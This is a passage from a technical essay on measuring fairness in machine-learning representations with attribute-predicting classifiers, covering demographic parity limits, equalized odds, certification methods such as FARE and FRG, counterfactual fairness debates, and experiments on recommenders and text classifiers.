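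McNamara and colleagues proved that the worst possible ratio of selection rates between groups depends on the single most revealing vector. Let $\eta$ be the highest probability of being a man given any vector. If the groups are equally large, a rule that selects only people with that vector selects women at $(1-\eta)/\eta$ times the rate for men. Every possible decision satisfies the 80% rule only if no vector makes either gender more than 55.6% likely. An average such as AUC cannot show that this condition holds. If the vectors fully reveal the gender of 5% of users and nothing about the gender of the rest, $J$ is only 0.05, but a site could show a job to 5% of men and to no women.

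### Equalized odds needs a separate test

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay it. One lender predicts repayment perfectly and approves exactly those 100 people. Another approves 50 men, all of whom would repay, and 50 women, of whom 40 would repay. The attacker in the last row sees only the decisions.

| | Perfect lender | Lender with equal approval rates |
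|---|---|---|
| Approved among those who would repay | 100% of men, 100% of women | 83% of men, 100% of women |
| Approved among those who would default | 0% of men, 0% of women | 0% of men, 17% of women |
| Best attacker's balanced accuracy | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The perfect lender satisfies equalized odds, yet an attacker that guesses that every approved applicant is a man gets a balanced accuracy of 0.60. The other lender's decisions contain no information about gender, but they violate equalized odds. An auditor who used attacker scores to rank the two on equalized odds would wrongly prefer the lender that violates it.

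To test equalized odds, the auditor trains one attacker only on people who would repay and another only on people who would default. The formula above then applies within each outcome. If the best attacker on people who would repay has a balanced accuracy of $b_1$, no rule can approve men and women in that group at rates more than $2b_1-1$ apart. For the perfect lender, both attackers perform at chance. For the other lender, an attacker on people who would repay can reach a balanced accuracy of 0.583, which corresponds to the gap of 17 points.

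*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) used the same idea in training, with a separate discriminator for each true outcome. The paper proved that if the two groups' vectors have the same distribution within each outcome, every classifier that uses the vectors satisfies equalized odds. The classifier's demographic parity gap is then at most the difference between the groups' base rates (their shares of positive outcomes). In the loan example that difference is 0.20, so an ordinary attacker could score up to 0.60 even if the attackers within each outcome did no better than chance.

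These attackers need more data. The test set of the Adult census data, often used to study income prediction, has 15,060 people. About 4,900 are women, and only about 560 of those women are high earners. For an attacker trained and tested only on high earners, the standard error of an AUC near chance is 0.013, versus 0.005 for the whole test set. In a film recommender, the true outcome is whether a user would like a particular film, so the auditor would need two attackers for each film.

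The recorded outcomes can also be unfair. If a company's past managers underrated women, satisfying equalized odds with respect to their ratings would preserve the bias. McNamara and colleagues note that when historical decisions are biased, measures that don't depend on them, such as demographic parity, may be more suitable.

### The cost of removing group information

The lender with equal approval rates wrongly turns down 10 men and wrongly approves 10 women, so its error rate is 10% in each group. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. The base rates here differ by 20 percentage points, so no lender with equal approval rates can have a lower total than this one.

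The proof takes two steps. A group's approval rate can differ from its share of people who would repay by at most its error rate, because each wrong decision moves one person. The shares are 60% and 40%, so errors must make up the whole difference of 20 points before the approval rates can meet. If the vectors still allow a gap of up to $J$, the same argument gives

$$\text{Err}_0+\text{Err}_1\ \ge\ |P(Y=1\mid A=0)-P(Y=1\mid A=1)|-J.$$

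Zhao and Gordon then trained income predictors on the Adult data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women are high earners. They varied how much weight the training objective gave to defeating a discriminator.

| Weight on the discriminator | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 |
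| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

The errors rose as the gap fell, but a weight of 5 removed more than four fifths of the gap while raising overall error by less than one percentage point. The theorem did not make even this increase necessary, because the errors without a discriminator already added up to more than the base-rate difference of 0.197. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 increased errors considerably and barely reduced the gap further.

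Part of the accuracy loss may come from the method rather than from fairness itself. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) shows how to construct representations that satisfy demographic parity for every classifier and still allow the same accuracy as the best fair classifier on the original data. The construction uses randomness and assumes that the designer knows the population's exact distribution and can use each person's group.

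In one example, the only deterministic rules that satisfy parity are to accept everyone or to reject everyone, and each is wrong about half the time. A rule that accepts some people by lottery can satisfy parity with an error rate of 37.5%, but the same person might get a different answer on a second try.

### New populations and new tasks

A representation that hides gender in one population may reveal it in another. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved that any rule that does not give everyone the same answer has a demographic parity gap almost as large as possible in some population. The proof constructs such a population. Because the rule's answer varies, some people in one group must get a yes and some in the other must get a no. A population made up only of these people has a gap of 1.

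Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank branch whose mix of applicants differs from the mix in the training data. The problem arises when the women or men who apply are different kinds of people from those in the audit. A change in group sizes alone would not cause it, because $J$ compares shares within each group.

Real populations also rarely change as much as the proof allows. If the distributions of women's and men's vectors each move by a total variation distance of at most 0.05, $J$ can rise by at most 0.10. But an auditor can't tell from an attacker score how far the distributions will move, and so should repeat the audit on each new population.

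Their second result concerns equalized odds when several companies use the same vectors for different predictions. Suppose the vectors allow perfect prediction of two outcomes, such as who would repay a loan and who would do well in a job. Suppose also that the outcomes are neither identical nor exact opposites, and that men and women differ in their rate of at least one. Then some rule based on the vectors violates equalized odds for one of the outcomes.

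A perfect predictor for one task is also a possible rule for the other. An employer could hire exactly the people who would repay a loan, and a bank could lend to exactly those who would do well in the job. Lechner and colleagues show that both rules can satisfy equalized odds only if men and women have equal rates of both outcomes. The theorem requires perfect predictions, so it does not establish how close a representation with ordinary accuracy can come to satisfying equalized odds for both. But passing an audit within one outcome does not show that a representation is fair for another.

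### Whether medical models should hide demographics

In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) respond to earlier findings that networks trained to diagnose diseases from chest X-rays also encode patients' demographics. They argue that preventing this can be the wrong goal.

The first objection is that diseases are not equally common in all groups. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men. If a model's vectors had the same distribution for both, it would diagnose breast cancer at the same rate in both, and many of those diagnoses would be wrong. The problem grows when a model diagnoses many diseases at once, because a correct list of diagnoses can itself reveal the patient's group.

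Matching the vectors only within each diagnosis avoids this problem, but it makes risk scores misleading. Suppose a score is three times as common among sick patients as among healthy ones, in both groups. If 10% of one group and 30% of the other have the disease, that score means a 25% risk in the first group and a 56% risk in the second. A doctor who reads it as the same risk for everyone will be wrong about at least one group.

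Matching can also erase differences in severity. If the men with a disease tend to have more advanced cases than the women, a model that gives both groups the same distribution of vectors must treat some mild cases in women like more severe cases in men. Petersen and colleagues point out that a model can achieve equal error rates without matching the vectors.

The case against matching is strongest where the differences in disease are real. But if doctors have often missed a disease in women, the recorded rate for women is too low, and a model that reproduces it repeats the doctors' mistakes. Petersen and colleagues accept that some recorded differences come from biased data collection, and that demographic parity may be a reasonable aim when hospitals allocate scarce resources.

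Petersen and colleagues suggest that encoding demographics could even be beneficial. A model might learn the diagnostically relevant aspects of sex or ethnicity as matters of degree, and so work better for patients who fit no standard category. They call this a "highly idealized view". Their main evidence is that a network trained to diagnose disease encoded far less about demographics than one trained to predict them. This shows that the diagnostic network left out some demographic information, but not that the rest was medically relevant. They conclude that encoding group membership does not in itself violate fairness, and recommend comparing how well a model works for different groups of patients.

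### When a limit on every rule is useful

An attacker score is most useful for fairness when the person who prepares the vectors does not know who will use them. McNamara and colleagues describe a credit bureau that prepares data, a bank that uses it to make decisions and a government authority that oversees both. The bureau can't control which model the bank trains, but a limit on $J$ covers every model the bank could train on the data, including one designed to discriminate. Developers of general-purpose text representations are in a similar position, because other people use their vectors for tasks the developers never considered.

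Checking the bank's own decisions would be a poor substitute because, as McNamara and colleagues warn, a bank might deliberately use a weak model in such a check to make the vectors appear fair.

Cerrato and colleagues see sharing vectors with outside users as the one advantage unique to fair representations. They recommend better-understood methods that constrain or adjust the decision directly if the developer knows which decision the model will make. A fairness limit on every possible decision rule can be needlessly strict for a user who wants only accurate predictions. For example, it would penalize vectors that let a lender predict repayment perfectly.

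### Turning the limit into a guarantee

The formula $J=2b-1$ requires the best possible attacker, and for ordinary neural vectors nobody can compute it. Jovanović and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only a limited number of different vectors. Their method, FARE, works as follows:

1. Train a decision tree that sorts people into cells by questions such as whether they are over 24, and give everyone in a cell the same vector. The training favours cells in which the groups are mixed.
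2. Count the members of each group in each cell, using people held out from the tree's training. Calculate an upper confidence limit on how well anyone could guess the group within that cell.
3. Average these limits over the cells, using another held-out set to estimate how many people fall in each, and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Convert the resulting limit on $b$ into a limit on $J$.

In each cell, the best attacker predicts the group that has the larger share of its members there. For example, if three cells contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the women and 40%, 30% and 30% of the men, then $b=(0.5+0.3+0.3)/2=0.55$ and $J=0.10$.

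For the patient vectors described above, the certified limit was 39.1 points with 95% confidence. All 24 additional classifiers had gaps below that limit. The certificate requires no assumptions about the classifier that a user trains, and Jovanović and colleagues extend it to equalized odds by applying the procedure separately for each true outcome.

FARE loses some information, and the limits it certifies are often high. Its best accuracy was up to 1.5 percentage points below that of a model without fairness constraints. When Jovanović and colleagues used the patient vectors for five new prediction tasks and kept the measured gap to at most 0.20, the certified limits were between 0.48 and 0.73. A guarantee that the gap is below 0.73 is of little practical use. The certificates were not necessarily loose, though, because a more unfair classifier than the one they measured might exist.

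FRG, a more recent method from *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), lets the user choose in advance a maximum gap and how often the method may exceed it. It trains a representation and an attacker on one part of the data, then measures the attacker's gap on another part. If the upper confidence limit on that gap is below the user's maximum, FRG releases the representation. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It doesn't try again on the same held-out data because, with enough attempts, a representation would eventually pass by chance.

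Suppose the maximum is 0.08, the permitted failure rate is 10% and the attacker's measured gap is 0.05. With 1,000 held-out people in each group, the upper confidence limit can be as high as 0.087, so the representation fails. With 4,000 in each group, it is at most 0.068 and the representation passes.

Luo and colleagues tested FRG on three datasets, with 20 training runs for each setting and a permitted failure rate of 10%. FRG kept the gap within the chosen maximum in at least 90% of runs, while most of the six competing methods exceeded it more often on at least some datasets. FARE also kept to the maximum, but its certified limits were often several times higher. Twenty runs are only modest evidence for a 90% guarantee, because a method that fails 20% of the time would still have about a one-in-five chance of two or fewer failures in 20 runs.

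FRG's larger weakness is that its guarantee assumes an optimal attacker. The confidence limit accounts for chance in which people were held out, but not for patterns the attacker failed to learn. Luo and colleagues approximate the optimal attacker with a separately trained model, so their guarantee, like an ordinary audit, depends on the unproven assumption that the trained attacker is close to optimal. FARE's limits are higher, but they don't depend on this assumption.

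Both certificates apply only to people from the same population as the data and to decisions based on the vectors alone. Lechner and colleagues proved that two sets of features can each be perfectly fair under every rule, yet allow maximum unfairness when combined. In the earlier two-sign example, each number alone has a $J$ of 0, but the two together have a $J$ of 1.

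## What an attacker score says about counterfactual fairness

Unlike demographic parity and equalized odds, which compare actual groups of people, counterfactual fairness concerns what would have happened to one person if their gender or ethnicity had been different. No dataset records that, so an attacker score can be evidence about counterfactual fairness only when combined with causal assumptions.

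### Two definitions

Kusner and colleagues define counterfactual fairness with a causal model. The model consists of observed variables, unobserved background variables $U$, and an equation that computes each observed variable from its causes. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with attribute $a$ and other observed features $x$, every result $y$ and every other value $a'$ of the attribute,

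$$P(\hat{Y}_{a}=y \mid x, a)=P(\hat{Y}_{a'}=y \mid x, a).$$

The subscript is the value the model assigns to the attribute before recomputing everything the attribute influences. Both sides describe the same person, whose actual attribute is $a$.

The red-car example shows how this works. Suppose a driver's liking for red cars is $X=A+U$, where $A$ is 1 for members of one race and 0 for everyone else, and $U$ is aggressiveness, which alone determines accidents. For a driver with $A=1$ and $X=3$, the calculation has three steps:

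1. Infer the background variable from the observed ones: $U=3-1=2$.
2. Set $A$ to 0.
3. Recompute the rest: $X=0+2=2$.

An insurer that prices by $X$ alone charges this driver for a 3 instead of a 2 because of race. An insurer that prices by $X-A$ uses 2 whatever the driver's race, so it is counterfactually fair, but it must know the driver's race to compute $X-A$. Kusner and colleagues also proved that any predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the attribute does not influence, directly or indirectly.

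Li and colleagues adapted the definition to recommenders. $L$ is the list a user receives, $z$ is the user's protected attribute, $z'$ is any other value of it, and $x$ stands for the user's other features:

$$P(L_{z} \mid x, z)=P(L_{z'} \mid x, z).$$

The formula has the same form, but $x$ covers fewer features. For Kusner and colleagues, $x$ includes every observed feature, even those the attribute influences, such as the colour of the car. Li and colleagues restrict it to features the attribute does not influence, which excludes the viewing history. Li and colleagues' definition therefore compares averages over everyone with the same $x$, and MovieLens records little about its users that could serve as $x$.

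### The argument from vectors to counterfactuals

Li and colleagues draw a causal graph of a typical recommender. A user's features influence the viewing history, the history determines the user's vector, and the vector determines the scores of the candidate items and so the list. From this graph they argue:

1. The attribute reaches the recommendations only through the user vector.
2. The vector is statistically independent of the attribute.
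3. Therefore, changing a user's attribute would not change the recommendations.

They apply this argument to attackers in both directions, accepting an AUC of about 0.5 as a pass and concluding from a successful attack that the recommender is not counterfactually fair.

The conclusion does not follow, even if both premises are true. Independence means that the vectors have the same distribution among actual men and actual women, but one woman's vector could still be different if she were a man.

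### Attackers at chance when gender changes every result

Suppose half of a job site's users are women, half of each gender have children, and gender does not affect who has them. The site records who is a parent. Let $Z$ be 1 for women and $X$ be 1 for parents. Each user's vector is a single number, $Z$ XOR $X$, which is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1 and 0 otherwise. The site shows senior jobs to users whose number is 1 and junior jobs to the rest.

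| User | Vector | Jobs shown | Jobs shown if the user's gender were different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman without children | 1 | Senior | Junior |
| Mother | 0 | Junior | Senior |
| Man without children | 0 | Junior | Senior |
| Father | 1 | Senior | Junior |

Half of the women and half of the men have a 1, so no attacker that sees only the vector can beat chance. The site also satisfies demographic parity. Yet a mother has no chance of seeing senior jobs, and would be certain to see them if she were a man. This is the largest possible violation of counterfactual fairness, and it affects every user.

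The attack fails because the effect of gender on parents cancels out its opposite effect on everyone else. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) excludes such cases by assuming faithfulness, which means that no causal effects cancel exactly. This assumption is often reasonable, because exact cancellation in nature would be a coincidence, but it is less reasonable for a model trained against a discriminator. That training rewards vectors from which gender is hard to predict overall, and cancelling the effects of gender achieves this as well as removing them.

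An auditor could find the problem by training one attacker on parents and another on non-parents. Each would identify the gender of everyone in its group. But if the site had never recorded who is a parent, and its model had inferred this from users' browsing, the auditor could not split the users this way. The site would also satisfy Li and colleagues' definition, because half of the women see senior jobs and half would see them if they were men. It would still violate Kusner and colleagues' definition, which also takes each user's browsing history into account.

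### Attackers at 80% when the attribute changes nothing

The reverse can also happen. Li and colleagues audited marital status, among other attributes, in their insurance data. Suppose half of a film site's users are married. Older users are more likely to be married and more likely to enjoy old films, but marrying doesn't change anyone's taste. Let $X$ be 1 for users who enjoy old films and 0 for everyone else, and suppose 80% of married users and 20% of unmarried users enjoy them. Each user's vector is $X$, and the site recommends *Casablanca* to everyone with a 1.

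An attacker predicts marital status correctly for 80% of users, and the demographic parity gap is 60 percentage points. But a married user who had stayed single would have the same taste, vector and recommendations. The site is therefore counterfactually fair with respect to marital status, although it would count as unfair under Li and colleagues' rule.

How much a successful attack reveals therefore depends on the attribute. Few things influence both a person's gender and their taste in films, so recovering gender from a user's vector is better evidence that gender influenced the vector. Even then, gender and taste may be associated because of who joins the site. If a site attracts men of all tastes but mainly women who like science fiction, an attacker can learn to predict gender from taste, even if gender influences nobody's taste.

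Common causes are harder to dismiss for ethnicity. Parents' ethnicity influences both a person's own ethnicity and the neighbourhood they grow up in. A lender that penalized certain neighbourhoods could therefore be counterfactually fair with respect to the applicant's own ethnicity. Kusner and colleagues respond that the auditor should usually treat such causes, such as a mother's race, as protected too.

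### Ways around the user vector

The premise that the attribute acts only through the user vector is doubtful too. The clearest exception is the rule against recommending films a user has already seen. Suppose a site gives every user the same vector and ranks *Titanic* first for everyone. If 60% of women and 30% of men have seen it, the site recommends it to 40% of women and 70% of men. An attacker can learn nothing about gender from the vectors, yet a woman might have received a different list had she been a man, because she might have seen different films.

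Vassøy and colleagues observed this in synthetic data. A baseline that recommended the most popular unseen items sometimes recommended one group's favoured items more often to the other group. Even random lists differed slightly between groups whose tastes had little in common. These differences violate the definition as written, though few people would call them discrimination. In Li and colleagues' own tests, the candidate films also depended on viewing history, because the tests ranked one film each user had watched among 100 the user had never watched.

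When users choose their own filters, as in Li and colleagues' system, their choices can be another way for a protected attribute to affect recommendations. They simulated these choices with coin flips during training, but real choices may depend on the attribute. If women turn on the gender filter more often than men do, gender influences which filter the site applies, and so which list a user gets. An attacker tested on vectors that have all passed through the same filter would miss this.

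Chen and colleagues also want item vectors to be independent of the user's attribute. In most systems these vectors are a weaker route for the attribute to affect recommendations, because they are the same for everyone. If one user's viewing history had been different, the vectors would have changed only a tiny amount, since they are learned from thousands of users. The route matters when the system also compares each candidate item directly with the items a user has watched.

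### Assumptions that would make the inference valid

Li and colleagues' definition compares the lists that women with features $x$ receive with the lists the same women would receive as men. An auditor can observe only the first. To estimate the second, the auditor can use actual men with features $x$, provided that these men and women do not differ in anything else that influences the lists, except through gender itself. Then

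$$P(L_{z'} \mid x, z)=P(L \mid x, z'),$$

and the definition holds if men and women with the same $x$ receive lists with the same distribution. An audit can support that conclusion under three conditions:

- Every influence of the attribute on the list passes through the vector.
- Among people with the same $x$, no common cause and no selection effect links the attribute to the vector.
- The best possible attacker performs at chance within each group of people with the same $x$.

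An ordinary audit trains its attackers on all users together, so it tests only a weaker version of the last condition. The job site would pass that audit but fail a test of the full condition. The other two conditions are claims about causes, so the auditor needs to know about the system and its users to check them.

Anthis and Veitch identify settings in which counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group measure. In one, a model predicts reoffending from police records, and race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether someone commits it. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity. If the attribute and the outcome both affect who enters the data, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds, and the auditor needs separate attackers for each outcome. This happens, for example, when wealthier people and sick people are more likely to have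 laboratory tests. If the attribute and the other features determine who enters the data, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to calibration. Calibration means that people with the same prediction have the same rate of actual outcomes in every group, which an attacker that predicts gender from vectors does not measure.

All three results assume that nothing causes the protected attribute, that no effects cancel, and that the attribute does not influence the true outcome. The last assumption is hard to defend for films, because the outcome is what a user watches, and gender may well influence that.

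### Whether counterfactual fairness is just demographic parity

An audit would not need most of these assumptions if counterfactual fairness were equivalent to demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that the two are nearly equivalent and proves a theorem in each direction.

They first argue that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, assuming that the background variables $U$ are independent of the attribute. If a predictor is counterfactually fair, women's predictions have the same distribution as the predictions they would receive as men. Because women and men have the same distribution of $U$, those counterfactual predictions have the same distribution as men's actual predictions. Women's and men's predictions therefore have the same distribution, which is demographic parity.

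For the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and declare its output to be the person's background variable. They then define a new predictor that returns this variable unchanged. In the resulting causal model, the attribute does not influence the background variable, so changing the attribute does not change the new predictor's output.

To apply this proof to the job site, we would rename the vector "ambition" and assume that gender has no influence on it. Under that causal model, each mother would see junior jobs whatever her gender, but the software would still compute the vector from her gender and parental status. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor satisfying demographic parity may violate counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given. Their theorem covers the case in which they can choose the model.

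Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, objects to that choice in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva argues that calling a calculated number a background variable does not make it a cause.

Silva's counterexample is a predictor that subtracts the group's average from each person's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose men average 60 on a test and women 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. A woman who scores 65 gets $(65-50)/10=1.5$. If scores are normally distributed in both groups, the rescaled scores have the same distribution for men and women, so demographic parity holds.

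Whether her own result would change depends on the correlation between a person's score as a woman and the same person's score as a man. If the correlation is 1, she would have scored 75 as a man, and her rescaled score would still be 1.5. If it is 0.5, her expected score as a man is 67.5, or 0.75 after rescaling. If it is 0, her expected score as a man is 60, or 0 after rescaling. Nobody can observe both scores for one person, so no data can show which correlation is right, and Silva points out that this is true even of data from experiments.

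Silva also argues that the theorem that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity holds in the simple case but can fail when the protected attribute shares causes with other features, as in the example about marriage and old films.

Silva is right that demographic parity and counterfactual fairness differ, but Rosenblatt and Witter's theorem is valid and gives auditors a useful test. If nothing influences both the protected attribute and the other variables, a model whose decisions violate demographic parity also violates counterfactual fairness. Passing the test does not show that a model is counterfactually fair. Recovering the attribute from a model's learned representations is weaker evidence of a violation, because the model's decisions may not depend on that information.

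A decision process can fail the test without being unjust. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for the well-known 1973 case in which the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of women than men to graduate study. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. If sex influences which department people apply to, a university that treats men and women identically within each department can violate both demographic parity and counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues mention variants of their definition that permit only some influences of the attribute, but someone has to decide which ones.

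Li and colleagues face the same choice. They consider counterfactual fairness more reasonable than equal admission rates because students of different genders may prefer different majors. But vectors fully independent of gender would erase those differences from the recommendations.

### Attacker scores under a counterfactual name

Recommenders based on language models raise a further difficulty, because they may have no single vector for each user. *UP5* (Hua, Ge and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that reads a prompt containing a user's number and the numbers of films, and answers with the number of a film. *UP5* states that removing the protected information is a sufficient condition for counterfactual fairness, and that researchers "thus" measure fairness by the AUC of attribute classifiers. Even if the condition were sufficient, a model that fails it could still be fair, and a classifier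 scoring at chance would not prove that the condition holds.

In Hua and colleagues' results, the AUC depends heavily on the attacker. When they asked the model directly for a user's gender, the AUC was at most 0.503. A classifier trained on the model's internal vectors reached 0.747. They then trained a short prompt prefix that made such a classifier fail, which lowered the AUC for gender to 0.542 and for age from 0.674 to 0.529. They took this as a sign of a high level of fairness.

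That classifier was given only the average of the vectors for the user's number, while the part of the model that picks the film uses the vectors for the whole prompt, including any films listed in it. Gender could therefore affect the recommendation through vectors the classifier wasn't given. Hua and colleagues also tested a probe with access to the whole prompt, and its AUC for gender was 0.518 after the fairness training. But this probe had been weaker than the classifier before the training, with an AUC of 0.708 for gender. For age and occupation, it scored exactly 0.5000 after the training, as a probe that gives everyone the same answer would.

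The practice continues in 2026. Cui, Wang and Ning (2026), in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, extend iterative null-space projection to a recommender built on a Llama model. They measure fairness by a "Counterfactual Leakage Gap":

$$\Delta_{CL}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\text{AUC}_i-0.5\right|,$$

where $\text{AUC}_i$ is an attacker's score for telling class $i$ of the attribute from all the others. The formula contains nothing counterfactual. In their comparison with UP5, the earlier model's AUC of 54.19% for gender simply becomes a gap of 4.19%.

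Their definition of counterfactual fairness has a similar problem. They say a person should receive the same recommendations under any other demographic label, but their formula compares $P(\cdot \mid A=a_i)$ with $P(\cdot \mid A=a_j)$. Unless the formula holds the rest of one user's representation fixed, it compares recommendations made to different people, which is demographic parity for recommendation lists.

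With all three MovieLens attributes removed together, the attackers' average gap from chance was 0.17 percentage points, and Cui and colleagues describe their results as "near-ideal counterfactual fairness". That gap is suspiciously small even as a measure of leakage. The formula ignores the sign of each deviation, so random variation alone makes the average positive. Attackers that ranked all 6,040 MovieLens users at random would have an average gap of about 1 point, according to the standard-error formula for AUC. Some of the attackers probably gave nearly everyone the same score, which would put their AUC very close to 0.5.

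Cui and colleagues justify their measure by saying that it is infeasible to test every counterfactual prompt, but an audit could test a sample of users. The main obstacle is constructing the prompts. The templates they show contain only user and film numbers, with no mention of gender, so they would need to know which films a woman would have watched as a man. Without a causal model to estimate this, their score measures leakage and should be called a leakage score.

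When a prompt states the user's gender, researchers can change that statement and compare the recommendations, though the viewing history stays the same. *FAIDER* (2026) evaluates fairness this way. *Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) did so for six families of language models and also measured how far the internal vectors moved. Across users, the correlation between the change in the vectors and the change in the recommendations was rarely above 0.22.

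## Experiments that compare attacker scores with model outputs

An attacker score limits how differently a model can treat two groups, but the actual difference may be smaller, and only experiments can show how closely the two are related in practice. Vassøy and colleagues tested this directly on recommenders in 2026. For each model, they measured how well a classifier could predict a user's gender or age from the user's vector (representation AUC) and how well another classifier could predict it from the top 40 items in the user's recommendation list (recommendation AUC). If the usual audit ranks recommenders correctly, a model with a lower representation AUC should also have a lower recommendation AUC.

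### Predicting gender from a list of films

Lists are harder to work with than vectors because MovieLens has thousands of films, and most appear in few lists. If an obscure western happens to appear in only two lists, both men's, a classifier can memorize that and apply a useless rule to new users.

Vassøy and colleagues tried two ways around this problem. The simpler one needs no trained classifier and gives each film a demographic ratio, the share of its viewers who belong to the smaller group. Women make up 28.3% of MovieLens users, so a film whose viewers are 60% women is watched disproportionately by women. A user's score is the median ratio of the 40 films recommended to them, and the AUC measures how well this score separates women from men.

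The median leaves out much of the information in a list. Suppose women's lists mixed films that mostly women watch with films that mostly men watch, while men's lists held only films with balanced audiences. The medians could be the same even though the lists would be easy to tell apart. A neural network that reads the whole list can in principle learn such patterns, so Vassøy and colleagues trained one too. As input, they gave it a vector for each film, computed so that films with the same fans had similar vectors. This made it harder for the network to memorize rare films.

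Vassøy and colleagues compared a basic recommender, a variational autoencoder without any fairness training, with three fairer versions. Two of these add and remove films from the user's viewing history until classifiers predict gender or age poorly from the resulting vector. The third passes the user's vector through a filter trained against discriminators. The data came from MovieLens, where all test users were new to the models, and from artificial datasets that usually had 4,000 users and 4,000 items. In the artificial data, the setting ε controls how much the two groups' tastes overlap, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (no difference).

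### The same attacker score with different recommendations

On MovieLens, recommendation AUC approached 0.5 for both gender and age while representation AUC was still about 0.6. By the conversion given earlier, an AUC of 0.6 means that some rule based on the vectors would produce a gap of at least 11 percentage points between the groups. The top-40 film recommendations did not seem to reflect any such rule. Vassøy and colleagues conclude that lowering the representation AUC further would probably make the recommendations less accurate without making them fairer.

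Models with the same representation AUC also differed in their recommendations. On artificial data with ε = 0.74, a history-editing model and the filtering model had similar recommendation AUCs, but the editing model's representation AUC was about 0.04 higher. An auditor who looked only at the representations would have called the filtering model fairer. On MovieLens, where the groups' tastes differ more, the pattern was reversed.

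Training for neutral vectors still helped. A history-editing model beat the basic autoencoder on every measure of its recommendations, except on datasets where the groups' tastes were nearly the same. Vassøy and colleagues also compared this training with using data in which the groups have more similar tastes. Both lowered the representation AUC, but recommendation AUC fell more when training caused a 0.1 drop in representation AUC than when the data caused the same drop. So neutral vectors are a useful training goal, even though the attacker score is a poor way to compare the resulting models.

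The experiment's main weakness is that its classifiers may miss small differences between lists. On the artificial data, the neural classifier found almost nothing once representation AUC fell below about 0.65. Vassøy and colleagues then built a simple test in which averaging the demographic ratios would give an AUC of about 0.6, and added a few random numbers to each item as noise. With lists of ten or more items, their neural networks routinely failed to beat 0.5. They accept that, for some models, an ideal classifier might recover as much from the lists as from the vectors. The lists also stop at 40 items, so the experiment would not detect differences further down.

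However, the attackers trained on the vectors were only logistic regressions. Stronger attackers might have scored above 0.6, which would widen the difference between vectors and lists.

Two measures that need no trained classifier support the finding that models with equal attacker scores can produce different outputs. One compares the smaller group's share of each item's recommendations with that group's share of the users. The other compares the rankings of the 40 items recommended most often to each group, and ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for rankings with no items in common. Both measures varied between models with the same representation AUC.

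These measures also have problems. A recommender that picks items at random has a recommendation AUC near 0.5, but it gets −1 on the comparison of rankings because the items it happens to pick most often for women differ from those it picks most often for men. A recommender that picks the most popular unseen items does well on both measures, but classifiers can often tell the groups' lists apart. An audit of outputs therefore also needs more than one measure.

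### Text classifiers that leak but treat groups more equally

Shen, Han and colleagues had already asked the same question about text classifiers in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (2022). They trained classifiers in eight ways on each of two tasks.

The first task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones. The protected groups were the same two dialects as in the experiment by Han and colleagues described earlier, and the training data again linked dialect to mood. The 8,000 test tweets had no such link. The second task was to choose a person's profession from 28 options using an online biography, with gender as the protected attribute.

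Shen and colleagues trained a neural attacker on the last hidden layer of each finished model. Leakage in the table is the attacker's accuracy. The fairness score is 100 minus the root mean square, across classes, of the gap between the groups' true positive rates in percentage points. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Training | Leakage, tweets | Fairness, tweets | Leakage, biographies | Fairness, biographies |
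|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness training | 87.9% | 61.2 | 98.0% | 85.1 |
| Iterative null-space projection | 86.7% | 85.6 | 97.6% | 88.6 |
| Diverse discriminators | 78.8% | 90.4 | 88.6% | 90.6 |
| Gate | 100.0% | 90.1 | 100.0% | 90.4 |
| FairBatch | 88.4% | 90.6 | 98.0% | 89.5 |
| EOGLB | 85.7% | 90.1 | 97.2% | 88.4 |
| Contrastive, all examples together | 54.2% | 88.1 | 76.3% | 84.3 |
| Contrastive, within each class | 80.1% | 84.1 | 84.9% | 85.2 |

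Gate gives the classifier the person's group as an extra input and balances the training data so that the classifier does not learn a false link between group and answer. FairBatch and EOGLB change how much each training example counts. Shen and colleagues' contrastive methods push apart the vectors of different classes and mix the vectors of different groups.

On tweets, an attacker could identify the dialect from Gate's vectors every time, yet Gate was slightly fairer than the contrastive model with 54.2% leakage. FairBatch leaked about as much as the model without fairness training, but it cut the gap in true positive rates from 38.8 points to 9.4. These cases show that a classifier can become much fairer while its vectors still reveal the protected attribute.

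Shen and colleagues concluded that leakage and fairness are uncorrelated. Across eight methods, they found correlations of 0.072 on tweets and −0.222 on biographies, counting low leakage as good. Eight methods are too few to support this conclusion. A correlation of 0.07 from eight points has a 95% interval from about −0.67 to 0.74, so the true relationship could be fairly strong in either direction.

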